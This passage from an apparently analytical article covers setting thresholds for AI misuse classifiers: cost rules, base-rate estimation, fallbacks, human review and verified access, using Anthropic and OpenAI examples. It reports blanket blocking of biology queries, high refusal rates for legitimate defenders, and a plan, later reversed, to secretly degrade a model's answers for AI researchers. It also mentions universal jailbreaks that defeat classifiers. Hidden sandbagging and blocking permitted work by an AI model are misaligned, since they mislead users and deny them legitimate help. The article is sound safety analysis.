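In a cascade, replacing the first stage changes which prompts reach the second. A new probe may escalate the same 5.5% of traffic as the old one but different prompts, some of which the second classifier has never scored. The provider therefore can't calculate the new joint false-positive rate from its old logs and has to run both stages again on a benign sample.

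## When misuse becomes more common or more harmful

The methods so far are all meant to hold the false-positive rate at a target the provider chose in advance. But if ten times as many people start asking for help with cyberattacks, or a new model makes each successful request ten times as damaging, the provider may prefer a higher rate, because the extra flags would stop more misuse, or worse misuse, than before.

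### The threshold with the lowest total cost

Let π be the base rate of misuse, c the cost of one false positive and h the harm from one missed misuse prompt. For a given score, let f₁ be its probability among misuse prompts and f₀ its probability among benign ones. Flagging every prompt with that score costs (1 − π) × f₀ × c in false positives, averaged over all traffic. Letting them pass costs π × f₁ × h in missed misuse. Flagging is cheaper when the second cost is larger, which means

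f₁ / f₀ > (1 − π) × c / (π × h)

The left side is the likelihood ratio from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The best rule still flags the prompts with the highest ratios, but the cut-off now depends on the base rate and the two costs instead of a target false-positive rate. Chair and Varshney's original fusion rule worked this way.

As an illustration, take a classifier that catches 90% of misuse at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with benign and misuse scores that follow bell curves of equal width. The likelihood ratio at that threshold is about 52. If 0.01% of prompts are misuse, this is the cheapest threshold for a provider that considers one miss as bad as about 190 false positives. The cheapest threshold then moves as follows:

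| Change | Likelihood-ratio cut-off | FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 0.1% | 90% |
| Misuse ten times as common | 5.2 | 0.52% | 96.5% |
| Each miss ten times as harmful | 5.2 | 0.52% | 96.5% |
| Both | 0.52 | 2.1% | 99% |
| Misuse a tenth as common | 520 | 0.015% | 77% |

A less accurate classifier would need a larger change. If its best threshold caught only 46% of misuse at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a tenfold rise in misuse would raise the best false-positive rate to 1%.

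A provider that keeps its old threshold when misuse becomes ten times as common in effect treats a miss as being as bad as 19 false positives instead of 190. Per million prompts, it wrongly flags 999 and misses 100 misuse prompts. The threshold that minimizes total harm, with a miss still counted as 190 false positives, would wrongly flag about 5,200 and miss 35. This lowers total harm by about 40%, but it adds about 65 false flags for each extra misuse prompt caught, and the users who are wrongly flagged may not think that is worthwhile.

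A miss can become more harmful even if users type the same prompts, because the harm depends on what the guarded model can do. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model had become more capable in cybersecurity. But a more capable model is also more useful to the people a classifier wrongly blocks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that broad access to dual-use cyber capabilities currently does more good than harm, because its tests suggest that models are better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out whole attacks. If a new model makes misses and false positives each ten times as harmful, the threshold that minimizes total harm stays the same.

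### Arguments over a fixed rate

Berlin controls the false-positive rate because a provider can measure it from benign prompts alone. A provider can also promise customers a fixed rate. A Cisco customer who chooses a setting that flags one harmless request in 1,000 can plan for that number, whatever attackers do. The cost rule needs estimates of the base rate and the harm of a miss, and nobody has a reliable figure for the harm of helping someone make a weapon. The rule also lets attackers annoy other users, since a flood of obvious misuse would lower the threshold for everyone and cause more harmless requests to be flagged.

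However, a fixed false-positive rate does not account for harm. Anthropic made this argument for Fable 5's biology classifier, when it accepted many false positives because missing misuse could be catastrophic.

A fixed rate can also give up detection when benign prompts become harder to classify, as Tehabsim and colleagues found when they recalibrated on real users' prompts. It isn't obvious that this is a mistake. In the bell-curve example, suppose that benign scores rise by half a standard deviation, while misuse stays at 0.01% of prompts and a miss still costs 190 false positives:

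| Threshold | FPR | Detection rate | Cost per million prompts, in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 0.48% | 90% | 6,700 |
| Reset to a rate of 0.1% | 0.1% | 78% | 5,200 |
| Cheapest | 0.16% | 82% | 5,000 |

Resetting the threshold brings the total harm from misses and false positives to only about 3% above the ideal, and the provider can do it without estimating misuse. Keeping most of the lost detections would have added false positives that did more harm than the detections prevented. If a miss were ten times as harmful, leaving the threshold unchanged would be better, with a total harm of about 24,000 compared with about 43,000 after resetting.

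### Estimating the base rate

Rearranging the flag-rate identity gives an estimate of how common misuse is:

base rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (detection rate − FPR)

When misuse is rare, the numerator is a small difference between two similar numbers, so a modest error in either one can swamp it. With a flag rate of 0.12%, the estimates are:

| Assumed FPR | Assumed detection rate | Estimated base rate |
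|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 90% | 0.044% |
| 0.10% | 90% | 0.022% |
| 0.12% | 90% | 0 |
| 0.10% | 45% | 0.045% |
| 0.10% | 9% | 0.22% |

The false-positive rates in the first three rows differ by 20%, which is within the sampling error of a calibration sample of 64,000 prompts. Moderate errors in the estimated base rate have a limited effect on the cost rule's result. Doubling the estimate would raise the optimal false-positive rate in the bell-curve example from 0.1% to only about 0.17%. But if the estimate were zero, the provider would stop flagging anything under this rule, so it would need to set a minimum.

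A stricter threshold gives a more stable estimate of the base rate of misuse. In the bell-curve example, a threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.01% still catches 74% of misuse. A 20% error in that false-positive rate changes the estimated base rate by about 0.003 percentage points, compared with 0.022 at the usual threshold. A provider could measure misuse with the stricter threshold and keep the usual one for flagging, but it would need ten times as many benign prompts to estimate the lower false-positive rate with the same relative precision. Alternatively, reviewers could count the misuse among the flagged prompts. This removes the false-positive rate from the calculation, but the provider still has to know the classifier's detection rate.

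A change in benign topics can make the cost rule move the threshold in the wrong direction. In the earlier biology example, the actual false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. If 0.01% of prompts were misuse and the classifier detected 90% of them, a provider that still assumed a 0.1% false-positive rate would estimate that 0.23% of prompts were misuse, 23 times the true share. Following the cost rule, it would then lower the threshold and flag even more biologists. A provider that holds the false-positive rate fixed would raise the threshold as soon as it measured the change.

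#### Label-shift estimators

Statisticians have more general estimators for label shift, where only the shares of the classes change. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) start with a classifier that gives each item a probability. To adjust a prompt's probability to a new base rate, the provider multiplies its odds of being misuse by

[new base rate / (1 − new base rate)] / [old base rate / (1 − old base rate)]

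If misuse becomes ten times as common, a prompt that had a 50% chance of being misuse now has about a 91% chance. The provider doesn't know the new base rate, so it starts with a guess, adjusts every prompt's probability to match, and uses the average as its next guess, repeating this until the guess stops changing. The method relies on the original probabilities being right, and the guard models that Liu, Huang and colleagues tested mostly gave very confident probabilities.

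Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) use only the classifier's decisions to estimate how common each class is in new data. They measure on old labelled data how often the classifier gives each label to prompts from each class, then find the mix of classes that would produce its decisions on the new data. This is the formula above when the only classes are benign prompts and misuse, and a small set of linear equations when cyberattacks and biology are separate classes.

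Both estimators assume that misuse looks the same as before, which new attacks can make false. Suppose a new jailbreak lowers the detection rate from 90% to 9% while misuse rises from 0.01% to 0.1% of prompts. The classifier still catches 90 misuse prompts per million, so the flag rate barely changes, the formula still gives 0.01%, and the provider would miss the tenfold rise in misuse.

Published detection rates don't solve this problem. OpenAI reports that its monitors for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity examples in a deliberately difficult test. But the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests, in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix those it received, but the institute expects to find similar ones.

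### Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic says it knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but its tests suggested the model could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable anywhere else. The alternative was to delay general access to the whole model by weeks or months while Anthropic improved the classifier.

The cost rule can justify blocking a whole subject. If one biology prompt in a million would help someone build a weapon, and the classifier can't tell which one, flagging them all does less harm than flagging none once a miss is more than a million times as harmful as a needless fallback. A pandemic would easily be that harmful, even though a fallback can do more harm than giving a slightly worse answer. Constantin (2026), in *'Access versus catastrophe'*, mentions users whose sessions stopped in the middle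 of a task. But the same argument could justify blocking almost any subject with a remote link to catastrophe, because it is hard to check whether the dangerous share is one in a million or one in a billion.

When Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules for the August 2026 update, it wrote detailed exemptions for benign uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, and created new training data. It says the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. The announcement gives no detection rate for either version, so it doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more misuse than the old one.

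The 85% fall in biology-related fallbacks that Anthropic first reported counts all biology flags, including correct ones. In September, Anthropic described the same update as firing 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is a different measure. If 800 of 1,000 fallbacks had come from these benign requests, an 85% fall among them would have reduced the total by only 68% if the other 200 had not changed. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the fallbacks came from these benign requests, or if the others fell by a similar share.

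If the September description is right, the false-positive rate on elementary questions fell to about 15% of its launch level. Anthropic doesn't give the launch rate, but if the first classifier flagged nearly all of these questions, as "almost all biology queries" suggests, the new one would still flag roughly one in seven.

Anthropic credits the improvement to a classifier that better separates benign from dual-use requests, which can reduce false positives with less loss of detection than raising the threshold. It does not say that biology became less dangerous or misuse less common.

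### OpenAI's cybersecurity figures

OpenAI also accepted more false positives as its models became more capable. It says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, and admits that they can create friction for benign users. If the older safeguards already caught more than a tenth of such activity, better detection alone can't explain the increase, which would require more misuse, a broader definition of misuse, or more false positives.

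The system card also gives a detection rate of 94.8% for the biology monitor, but no false-positive rates alongside these figures. On its *Cyber Safety* page, OpenAI expected the checks on GPT-5.3-Codex to affect "a very small portion of traffic". OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers newer models, says "only a small portion". Neither phrase separates correct flags from false ones. The closest published figures are refusal rates for the models themselves, without the monitors. On a test of benign biology prompts, GPT-5.5 refused 8.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1%.

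Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates from leading models. OpenAI also measures how often its models complete advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. According to The Next Web, GPT-5.6 Sol completes 1.5% of these with standard safeguards, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted defenders, completes 95%. OpenAI deliberately restricts such work for ordinary users, so not all of the 98.5% that Sol doesn't complete are false positives, but a security tester using Sol with permission to attack a system would still be refused almost every time.

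### Milder responses to a flag

A flag doesn't have to end in a refusal. Suppose a prompt has a probability p of being misuse, and a response costs a benign user c and prevents a share r of the harm h. The response is better than doing nothing when

p × r × h > (1 − p) × c

Suppose a missed misuse prompt does 2,000 units of harm. Blocking prevents all of that harm but does 10 units of harm to a benign user, while falling back to a weaker model prevents 90% of it and does 1 unit of harm to a benign user. If blocking is the only option, the provider should block prompts with at least a 0.5% chance of being misuse. With both options, it should use the fallback from about 0.06% and block only from about 4.3%. With the fallback, the system intervenes on more benign prompts, but most of the affected users suffer a tenth of the harm that blocking would do, so comparing the two systems' false-positive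 rates would be misleading.

The safety of a fallback depends on the weaker model that answers flagged requests. If switching to that model prevented half the harm instead of 90%, the provider should start blocking at about 0.9%. This dependence matters more as providers upgrade the fallback model. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* reported in June that flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. By August, biology requests went to the newer Opus 5, which Anthropic says is less capable than Fable 5 in biology and can't help a malicious user as much.

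Users also need to know that a fallback has happened. Anthropic originally planned to limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models without telling users. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reports that the company apologized and decided to make the safeguard visible. Hiding the safeguard gives attackers less feedback for rewording their prompts, but after a false positive, a researcher may trust a deliberately weakened answer.

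#### Human review

Human reviewers can look at evidence that a single prompt doesn't contain. When an account reaches certain risk thresholds, OpenAI reviews it more deeply with automated tools and, in some cases, manually. Depending on the result, it may monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access or ban it. OpenAI calls this a coarse tool. Companies that build on its models can attach an identifier to each of their own users, so that everyone else doesn't lose access because of one suspicious person.

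Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that one scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, which can be legitimate research. Anthropic closed several accounts because their users had also hidden their location and the purpose of their work. It could not establish whether these users meant harm, so even after the review nobody could say which closures were false positives.

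Review also takes time. The platform that Nixon and colleagues studied averaged 190 requests per second. At that volume, a flag rate of 0.109% produces about 18,000 flags a day. If each review took two minutes, the work would take about 75 full-time reviewers. If misuse rose tenfold and the threshold were lowered according to the cost rule, it would take over 400. Human review is therefore more practical for a small number of accounts than for every flagged prompt.

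#### Verified access and higher-risk accounts

A provider can also set different thresholds for different groups of users, because the cost rule depends on the base rate of misuse, which differs between groups. If verified security professionals misuse the model less often than other users, the provider can flag fewer of their requests, even if it considers a miss equally harmful in both groups.

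OpenAI introduced verified access for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). According to OpenAI, individuals now need a paid plan, stronger account security and a hardware security key. The key makes it harder for an attacker to take over a trusted account. These requirements are a modest burden for professionals but may keep out students and unpaid maintainers of open-source software.

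Verification doesn't remove every restriction. The Next Web reports that Daybreak Blue, one level of OpenAI's access programme, raises Sol's completion rate on advanced requests only from 1.5% to 2%. Nearly all of the increase in completion rate comes from access to the specialised model. Anthropic runs similar programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter boundary for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates at its highest level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra itself to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from these users.

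In the bell-curve example, a 1% base rate of misuse would justify a false-positive rate of 2.1% for the higher-risk accounts, compared with 0.1% for everyone else. If these accounts sent 0.5% of benign prompts, the overall false-positive rate would rise only to 0.11%. That average would hide how much more often innocent people in the higher-risk group are flagged, which is 21 times the rate for everyone else. Some of them may be security researchers who are in that group because of earlier false positives.

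#### Redrawing the policy boundary

When a task is permitted outright, users don't have to go through verification or be sent to a fallback model. Fable 5.1's policy now allows searching for software vulnerabilities, but requests for exploits, penetration tests or scans of compiled programs still go to weaker models. Anthropic reports that cybersecurity false positives fell by 60% after this change, but elsewhere in the same announcement it describes the 60% as a fall in interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool. Like the 85%, the figure may therefore include correct flags.

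The boundary between permitted and blocked tasks should depend on how much each task adds to the potential harm. Attackers and defenders both need to find vulnerabilities, so permitting the search gives both some help. Anthropic is betting that defenders gain more from it, and that blocking the later steps still prevents most of the damage. If models get better at turning a known vulnerability into a working attack, missing an exploit request will become more harmful, even if the rules stay the same.
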